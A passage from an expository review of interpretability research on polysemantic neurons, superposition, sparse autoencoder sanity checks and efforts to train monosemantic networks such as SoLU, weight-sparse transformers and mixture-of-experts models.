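### Directions close to their random starting points

These results depend on the assumption that an autoencoder with clear, useful directions has found the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this assumption on artificial data. They combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 directions.

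When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, which allows only a fixed number of active directions on each input, found 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth kind found 43 percent and the other three found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common features.

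This test is severe because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features produce cross-talk of about 0.4 compared with a signal of 1. Still, the test shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activity fairly well with the wrong directions. The features it misses are mostly rare ones, which should be the most likely to share neurons.

In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored almost as well as an autoencoder without this restriction:

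| Measure | Normal training | Close to random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions that stay "close to random" still leave considerable room for learning. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise this to about 0.6 while the direction keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. The restriction also did not apply to the weights that determine when each direction is active, so training could change them freely.

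Korznikov and colleagues also kept the directions completely fixed, which reduced the explained variance to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6. Performance at detecting a concept with one direction hardly changed. They suggest that among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a given concept by chance.

They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and don't conclude that the method fails. The results weaken the evidence from high interpretability scores much more than the evidence for the Arabic-script feature. None of the four measures tests whether autoencoders trained on separate models learn the same directions, as they did for Arabic script.

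### Why a longer list doesn't mean more features

We can't count a model's features by counting the directions on a list, even if every direction is meaningful. The researcher chooses the length of the list, and an autoencoder with spare capacity will learn to use extra directions.

The penalty on active directions encourages this. On the Korean web page, the values for Korean and HTML add up to 3. If the autoencoder adds a third direction that points toward (2.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the same activity with a single value of 2.72, the length of that vector. The new direction, "Korean web page", reduces the penalty but represents nothing that the other two did not.

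One of the longer lists from Bricken and colleagues has over a hundred directions that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes known problems including duplicate directions, split features and directions that change from one training run to the next.

Some features may need more than one dimension. For example, a model could represent the time of year as a point on a circle in two dimensions, with late December close to early January. A sparse autoencoder can only approximate this circle, using a set of separate directions. If it uses one direction at a time, 6 evenly spaced directions explain 91 percent of the variance, 12 explain 98 percent and 30 explain 99.6 percent. Counting each direction as a feature would then give as many as 30 features in two dimensions, although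 the model tracks only one quantity.

Language models do seem to use such shapes. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a study from October 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which found geometric structure in how a language model carries out a counting task. (A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface.)

One could also treat each month as a separate feature. Twelve directions in a plane would then count as superposition, because they overlap and a suitable readout can tell them apart. But as with the days of the week, the overlap would reflect the months' order, not a shortage of dimensions.

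### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that the 512-neuron layer has more features than neurons is strong but indirect. The total would exceed 512 if only about one in seven of the 3,636 active directions were a separate feature. However, the human ratings covered just 162 units, including neurons, so the claim relies on extrapolation from a sample. It also requires that most of the other directions on the list are not just fragments or combinations of a few hundred features. The list for Claude 3 Sonnet is far longer, but the same uncertainty applies.

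Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also questions whether neurons are as confusing as they seemed in 2023. It reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B at the interpretability company Goodfire. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90 percent of these sides had one main role, often with related offshoots, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that gradually extend to related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself".

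Cammarata also rejects the best-known example from image networks, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found that circuit in 2019, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. If that is right, the dog neurons were not storing the car feature.

Cammarata acknowledges that the audit's figures depend on how one defines a single role and how much weight one gives to weak activations. Looking only at strong activations can make a neuron seem to have fewer meanings than it does. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 percent. This shows that few neurons matter on any one input, but those few could still have different meanings on other inputs.

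Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on sparse autoencoders, long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

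## Polysemantic neurons in networks with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that a layer has more features than neurons, because they can also appear when every feature could have its own neuron. Some neurons only look polysemantic, for instance because one word has two senses, as Ait Hou and Hwa found. Others respond to unrelated features for reasons that have little or nothing to do with superposition.

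### Features at an angle to the neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with Korean text along (1, 0) and HTML along (0, 1). Turning both directions by 45 degrees changes the activations as follows:

| Features present | Before turning | After turning |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| HTML only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

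After the turn, both neurons respond to both features instead of one each. The new directions still have a dot product of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they don't overlap, and readings along them are still exact. When both features are present, the reading for Korean is 0 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, and the reading for HTML is also 1. Shi and colleagues point out that turning the directions back restores the original neurons with no loss of information.

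Feature sparsity has no role in this example, since the readings are exact however often the two features occur together.

A ReLU interferes with such a rotation because it would turn the −0.71 for HTML into zero, and a page with HTML alone would then give a reading of 0.5 for both features. Two lists of nonnegative numbers are perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both, so perpendicular features can't share a neuron if features can only raise activations from zero. They can share one if the neurons have a positive baseline that some features lower. With a bias of 1 on each neuron, HTML alone gives (0.29, 1.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Some features do lower activations, as Arabic script does in the model of Bricken and colleagues.

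Training may also have little reason to line features up with neurons. In the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, turning all the feature directions together doesn't change the output. In other cases, the calculation itself requires a mixture. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers, which a layer can do with the formula

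xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

Neurons that approximate the two squares respond to both x and y, although the network has only two inputs to represent. One could also say that the layer's real features are x + y and x − y, in which case the neurons are monosemantic and the observer picked the wrong labels.

The essay adds that sparsity can weaken the incentive to align features with neurons. Some errors from misalignment appear only when two features are active together. If each is active independently with p = 0.001, both are active on one input in a million, and other influences on training can easily outweigh such rare errors.

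### Two features that start on the same neuron

Features that line up with neurons can also end up sharing one by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed this in a network similar to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The network stores n features in m neurons, reads each feature along its own direction and applies a ReLU to the output. It has no biases, and exactly one feature is active on each input. Unlike in the earlier toy models, m is at least n, so each feature could have its own neuron.

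The loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. There is no ReLU in the middle layer, so only this penalty gives the neurons' axes a special status. Training then goes through three stages:

1. **Random start.** Every feature begins with a small random weight on every neuron, and one of these weights happens to be the largest.
2. **Competition.** To bring the feature's direction to length one, training increases each weight in proportion to its size. The penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate, whatever their size. Large weights therefore grow while small ones fall to zero, until only one is left, usually the one that started out largest.
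3. **Collision.** Two features may have their largest weights on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training shrinks both weights until at least one feature loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart.

The size that a weight needs in order to survive increases during training. Apart from constant factors, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

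λ / (1 − |wᵢ|²),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and |wᵢ| is the length of the feature's direction. With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the small weights disappear, the length gets closer to one and the threshold rises, which eliminates larger weights in turn.

The chance that two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and about half of the colliding pairs have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

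n² / (4m).

For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Neurons (m) | Polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As predicted, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. The predicted factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate.

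Adding neurons therefore makes these accidents unlikely only when m is close to n², which for a million features would be a trillion neurons. But polysemantic neurons become a small share of the network much sooner. That share is about (n/m)²/4, so with ten neurons per feature it is only 0.25 percent.

Sparsity has a different role here than in superposition. When neurons are scarce, sparsity makes sharing a neuron better than dropping a feature. In this network, sharing has no advantage, because separate neurons would give a loss at least as low. Sparsity only keeps the error from accidental sharing small enough for the sharing to last. Even if two features were active independently, each with probability 0.001, storing them in opposite directions would cause an average squared error of only two millionths, compared with zero for separate neurons.

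In the experiment, two features are never active together. One reader objected that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features were often active at the same time. The researchers agreed that their result depends on features not occurring together, but argued that most unrelated features rarely do in practice. They had not tested how often features would need to be active together to separate into different neurons.

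They also acknowledge that penalties on activations are not very common, and that the neurons' axes in modern networks usually get their special status in other ways, such as from the activation function. A later paper on the same work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

Ivanov and colleagues use the similar term "incidental interference" more broadly, for any sharing between features that rarely occur together, including sharing that saves space.

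### A loss that favors ambiguous neurons

In the accident just described, a later layer can still distinguish the two features by the sign of the activation. Bricken and colleagues describe a case where later layers can't distinguish the features, and the network has a lower loss as a result.

A single neuron, which is either on or off, helps predict the next token. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The loss is cross-entropy, which language models normally use. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

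If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty, and the loss on those inputs is zero. On the other three quarters of inputs, it gives each of three tokens a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2, so the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

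This depends on the loss function. With squared error, a neuron for A alone gives an error of zero on A and (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 on each of the other features, for an average of 1/2. A neuron for A and B gives (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 on every input, so the two arrangements are equally good. If A mattered more than the other features, the neuron for A alone would be better.

A neuron dedicated to one feature lowers the cross-entropy loss less when features are rarer. With 1,000 equally common features instead of four, the loss without any neuron is ln 1,000, or 6.91. A dedicated neuron lowers it by only 0.008, while a neuron that is on for half of the features lowers it by 0.69.

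Nothing is in superposition in this example, since no readout can distinguish A from B using a neuron that responds identically to both. But the model is still short of neurons. With three, it could use one each for A, B and C, leave them all off for D, and predict every token correctly. A shortage of neurons can therefore make them polysemantic even if the network doesn't compensate by using overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of polysemanticity when they trained networks with only one active neuron at a time.

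### Protection against noise

Noise can make it useful to spread each feature over several neurons. Dropout, a common training method, sets a random selection of neurons to zero on each input. If a feature has only one neuron, it disappears whenever that neuron drops out.

Sharing neurons can protect against neurons dropping out, even when there are as many neurons as features. For example, seven features can use seven neurons, numbered 1 to 7, in the sets 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, so that each neuron responds to three features. Any two features share exactly one neuron, so any two active neurons identify the feature, provided that only one feature is active. If each neuron drops out with a probability of 10 percent, this code loses a feature 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if each feature had its own neuron.

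Sparsity matters here because the protection is weaker when several features are active together. Width also matters, because with 21 neurons each feature could have three of its own, and the network would be well protected without any polysemantic neurons.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how error correction affects the information capacity of a deep network under dropout. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, a code without redundancy keeps (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity, while a code that corrects errors at every layer keeps 1 − D. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps 11 percent and the error-correcting code keeps 80 percent.

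They also measured how activity varies in trained image networks. With more dropout, the variation was generally concentrated in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. The variation was spread more evenly in a large language model, which suggests a less redundant code by the same measure. These measurements describe whole layers, so they don't show how many neurons respond to unrelated features.

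Marshall and Kirchner expect a network with more features than neurons to benefit from superposition, and they don't present noise as a replacement for it. In such a network, redundancy uses up some of the capacity that would otherwise hold more features.

### Features that are not single directions

All of these explanations treat features as directions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions may be the wrong unit of analysis. If a feature is a direction, scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction should only make the feature stronger. But when the researchers scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah.

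Activity along a single direction can have one effect when it is weak and a different one when it is strong, because later neurons have thresholds. Suppose the activity has size s along some direction, and two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(3s − 6). At s = 1, their activations are 1 and 0. At s = 5, they are 5 and 9, so the second neuron has the larger activation.

Black and colleagues propose describing a network by regions instead. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of possible activities into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes, and within each region the network is a linear function. Black and colleagues report that a polysemantic direction can pass through several regions that each have a single meaning.

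Neurons can become polysemantic without rare features or a shortage of neurons. Regions of activation space are much harder to work with than directions, because their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues also consider the view that features are directions partly right, since scaling the activations often leads to a related category. They suggest that this view holds within a limited range of activity.

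### Telling the causes apart

A list of a neuron's meanings can't show why it has them. Each cause does, however, predict something that superposition does not:

| Cause | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|
| Features at an angle | The layer has at most m features, and their directions are perpendicular |
| Accident of training | A new random start puts different features together, even in a layer with room for all of them |
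| Ambiguous neuron | No readout of the whole layer can separate the neuron's features |
| Protection against noise | Neurons become more polysemantic with more dropout, at the same width and with the same data |
| Features that aren't directions | The meaning changes when all activations in the layer grow by the same factor |

The last test requires changing the size of the whole layer's activity while keeping its direction fixed. Comparing a neuron's strong and weak activations isn't enough, because an ordinary neuron in superposition might respond to Korean text at high activations and HTML at low ones.

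Retraining a network from new initial weights can help distinguish accidental sharing of neurons from superposition, because accidental sharing depends on those weights. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, the chance that a particular pair of features shares a neuron again is only about 1/(2m). Superposition should repeat the same pairings more often, because features that never occur together are well suited to sharing a neuron in every training run. The difference may be hard to see in practice, since a rare feature could be paired with many others equally well.

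Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a way to undo accidental polysemanticity, which is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. They don't report trying it. A successful split would also be hard to interpret, because the extra neuron would relieve any shortage of neurons.

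It is still unclear whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether one can tell from the finished network alone. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from rotation, noise or superposition, and there are no established estimates of how much comes from ambiguous neurons or from features that aren't directions.

### Why a shortage of neurons remains the leading explanation

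Recent works still describe polysemantic neurons mainly as a result of limited space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls them a possible "efficient coding strategy under dimension pressure". The abstract of *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity* (2026) says they are hypothesized to come from superposition of sparse features. These statements show that many researchers assume this explanation, but they aren't tests of it. The limits of the alternative explanations are a better reason to accept it.

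In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, at most about a quarter of the neurons become polysemantic by accident when there is room for every feature. Each neuron can hold at most two features, one for each sign, so this mechanism can't produce a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Lecomte and colleagues note that features might instead share a neuron if the context shows which one is present, which might allow more than two per neuron.

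The same neuron is also hard to explain by rotation. A ReLU restricts how perpendicular features can share neurons, and no obvious calculation would require a mixture of these four things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping the alternatives in mind, but accepts that rotation doesn't explain the clearest cases in language models. It gives no example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and says superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity.

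Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation either, because the feature present can often be identified from the activations of other neurons. Three neurons in a Pythia model each responded to many unrelated word sequences, but the sum of their activations identified "social security" almost perfectly.

The most important reason is the likely number of features. In the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the sparse autoencoder found about seven active directions for every neuron. If the layer has more features than neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. Chance may affect which features share a neuron, and noise may affect how many neurons each feature spreads across, but neither is needed to explain why features share neurons.

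That argument depends on the count being right. If the layer turned out to have room for every feature, its polysemantic neurons would have to come from the other causes.

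## Attempts to train networks with one meaning per neuron

Researchers can also test the shortage explanation without counting features. If neurons take on several meanings because a network has too few neurons for its features, then forcing each neuron to have a single meaning should make the network worse at its task, and adding neurons should make shared neurons less common. Researchers have tried both since 2022, mostly to make networks easier to understand.

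### Penalizing activity

Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty to the loss. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the middle layer's activations.

Suppose an active feature has the value 1 and a direction of length one. If it uses a single neuron, the penalty adds λ to the loss. If it is spread evenly over four neurons, each has an activation of 1/2, and the penalty adds 2λ. Dropping the feature instead adds its importance to the loss. With λ = 0.1, a feature of importance 0.15 therefore adds less to the loss when stored on its own neuron than when dropped, but more when spread across four. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe the penalty as removing features below some threshold of importance, especially those that don't line up with neurons.

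The penalty also raised the networks' loss on their task. The shortage explanation predicts this, but the higher loss isn't strong evidence for that explanation, because an L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of the remaining features. That would raise the loss even in a network where no features shared neurons.

Elhage and colleagues expected that slightly reducing superposition would hardly affect the loss, because if training has found the best amount of superposition, a small change in either direction should make little difference. They expected that removing all of it from a real language model would raise the loss substantially.

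### An activation function that favors single neurons

A few months earlier, some of the same researchers had tried changing the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in language models with one they called SoLU. If xᵢ is the weighted sum for neuron i, its activation is

xᵢ × e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₘ).

Each neuron's fraction is its share of a fixed total, and the neurons with the largest sums get most of it. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron is therefore almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four shrinks to a quarter of its size.

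With SoLU alone, models performed about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. This removed the performance gap in models with up to 64 layers.

To measure interpretability, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of five neurons out of the 60 tested from each model, which could easily be due to chance.

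The LayerNorm may also have reintroduced polysemanticity. When no neuron is strongly active, it enlarges the weak activations, so features spread over many neurons can still affect later layers. One researcher checked this with about a thousand examples on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blind, but it suggests SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others.

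*Softmax Linear Units* treats these results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm let them through. However, the researchers had added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it may have helped for those reasons too. They also lost confidence in their measure because it covers only strong activations, a particular problem for an architecture designed to make those cleaner.

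### Toy networks with more neurons than features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built toy networks in which they could vary the number of neurons independently. Each input had 512 features, eight of them active on average, compressed into 64 numbers along fixed random directions. A layer of ReLU neurons received these numbers, and a linear output had to recover all 512 feature values.

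To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Polysemantic neurons can therefore persist in a network with twice as many neurons as features, even when they don't lower the loss.

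The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably help to filter out interference. When Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, training produced many more monosemantic neurons. The effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons | Loss compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| More than 512 | lower |

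Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons for their features. The last two rows fit this view, since monosemantic neurons stop being a disadvantage once there are enough for every feature. The first row fits less well, because the smallest networks had the greatest shortage of neurons but performed no worse when monosemantic.

Making features more common made neurons more polysemantic here, whereas it had reduced sharing in the earlier toy networks. Almost no neurons were monosemantic once about 128 features were active at a time. This is probably because the features already overlapped in the 64 input numbers, so with that many active, a neuron could no longer reliably pick out one of them.

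More neurons also require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by giving each neuron a fixed random selection of connections, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

### One active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because every pattern of activity lies along a single neuron's axis and these axes are perpendicular. The neurons still didn't have clean interpretations.

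The researchers attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which can favor ambiguous neurons. Jermyn and colleagues trained their toy networks with squared error, which doesn't necessarily favor them. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make language models fully monosemantic, and they turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

This result isn't evidence against a shortage of neurons as the underlying cause, because allowing only one neuron to be active at a time makes the shortage worse. A layer of m neurons can then produce only m patterns, ignoring differences in strength.

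A milder restriction may work better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small language models that keep few neurons active in each layer. Their neurons specialize in surface grammar patterns, characters' states and simple narrative conventions. The models have only five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, so they are too small to show whether neurons would also specialize in abstract ideas. The paper proposes training larger models that balance width against sparsity.

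### More neurons with the same number of weights

A wider network usually has more weights as well as more neurons, so its better performance could come from either. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated the two effects by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They trained an ordinary network, then split each neuron into two or four sub-neurons and divided its inputs among them. They removed the smallest weights to keep the total unchanged, and continued training both the original and the split network.

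In one test, the network received 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four and had to report whether any group had all four inputs true. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7 percent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised its accuracy to 99.4 percent when each group of inputs stayed together, and to 88.7 percent when the inputs were split at random.

A random split helps because two groups interfere in a neuron only if that neuron receives the inputs of both. Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting neurons in two makes it 128 times rarer for all eight inputs of two groups to reach the same neuron. But a random split can also separate inputs that belong together. If we divide 32 inputs into two random halves, a given group of four stays together only about 10 percent of the time. With eight neurons, about 43 percent of groups are separated in all of them, which may be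 why random splitting achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on patterns in the weights. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit comes mainly from fewer collisions between features, whatever the exact grouping. They also say that their method probably didn't find the true features of the images, so a correct grouping might still do better than a random one.

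In the true-or-false tasks, two measures of sharing improved along with accuracy. The features' total capacity increased, meaning their directions overlapped less. The weights of different neurons also became less similar in all but one setting. This second change is partly automatic, because two neurons with no inputs in common always have perpendicular weights.

A better test is the comparison with networks that had the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights but whose sub-neurons could share inputs. These generally performed worse, so extra neurons alone don't explain the gains. The gains were also largest when neurons were few relative to features, as the shortage explanation predicts. In image classification, the gains shrank as networks became wider, but shrank less when the number of image classes also grew.

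To make a trained network easier to interpret, *DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron into one subunit for each concept the neuron responds to. Inputs that clearly matter more to some concepts go to those concepts' subunits, and all the subunits share the remaining inputs equally. The subunits' weights always add up to the original neuron's weights. Because the method is meant to leave the network's behavior unchanged, it can't show whether the network performed worse because concepts shared neurons.

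### Language models with mostly zero weights

Restricting a network's connections is another way to discourage sharing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They also allowed only one in four activations to be nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a feature over many neurons.

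The researchers looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent parts of ordinary models with the same overall loss. To close a quotation with the right kind of mark, one model used two neurons and part of an attention layer, which copies information between tokens. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

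The size of such a circuit measures how compactly a model does a task, not how many meanings each neuron has. Gao and colleagues checked individual parts of the quotation circuit on the full range of training text and found that some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

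The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. This overstates how much capacity a network saves by sharing neurons between features, because some of the extra computation comes from inefficient training that leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The tradeoff is clearer in models of a fixed size, where sparser weights gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave simpler circuits and better predictions.

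That improvement suggests that polysemanticity comes partly from a shortage of neurons. Gao and colleagues say the remaining polysemanticity might disappear in much wider models, since their models' layers were thousands of units wide while large sparse autoencoders have millions of directions. But they also think a little superposition may always be useful. Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

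Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule describing that text. For one weight, the affected text contained words such as "called" and "shouted".

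A good rule had to meet two conditions. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with rules that reliably passed on new text:

| Model | Most weights zero? | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | Yes | 15% |
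| Small model trained on simple stories | Yes | 9.6% |
| Same design and stories, no restriction on weights | No | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | No | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in whether most of their weights are zero. Forcing most weights to zero made reliable rules about six times as common, but most of the nonzero weights still had none.

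### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models, an existing type of language model, should have less superposition. Such a model divides the neurons of a layer into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more neurons without doing more computation per token.

In an ordinary layer, a neuron takes the same amount of computation whether or not it is active. If only active neurons required computation, sharing a neuron between features would have little advantage. Suppose four features are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens, so that a neuron they share is active on about 0.4 percent. Four separate neurons, each active on 0.1 percent, would need no more computation in total than the shared one, and they would avoid interference between the features. Mixture-of-experts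 models save only some of this computation, because they can skip neurons only in whole blocks.

Toy networks support the prediction. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy mixture-of-experts models were consistently more monosemantic than ordinary ones at a comparable loss. The mixture-of-experts models also showed no sudden jump between sharing and not sharing, unlike the toy networks of 2022.

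*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested the prediction on 12 trained language models. It used sparse probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, using 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough to detect a concept. The probes did worse on ordinary models, especially with only one neuron.

The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token. Total size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses all seven billion.

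The comparison favors the experts in some ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already filtered out some unrelated text. They also chose the best expert for each concept, which gave mixture-of-experts models more chances to do well. A successful one-neuron probe also doesn't show that the neuron has no other meanings, and Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic.

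*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) used the same method for concepts related to personalization and also found that mixture-of-experts models did better, with a wide gap at one neuron.

Mixture-of-experts models are now the leading design for large language models because they are efficient, so any reduction in sharing doesn't seem to make them less capable for a given amount of computation. They do need more memory, since the model has to store all of its experts.

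*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that even neurons specialized for one subject area often overlap with those for other areas. These neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic. Herbst and colleagues found that experts often specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects. A neuron for closing brackets could be important in both mathematics and physics papers while having only one meaning.
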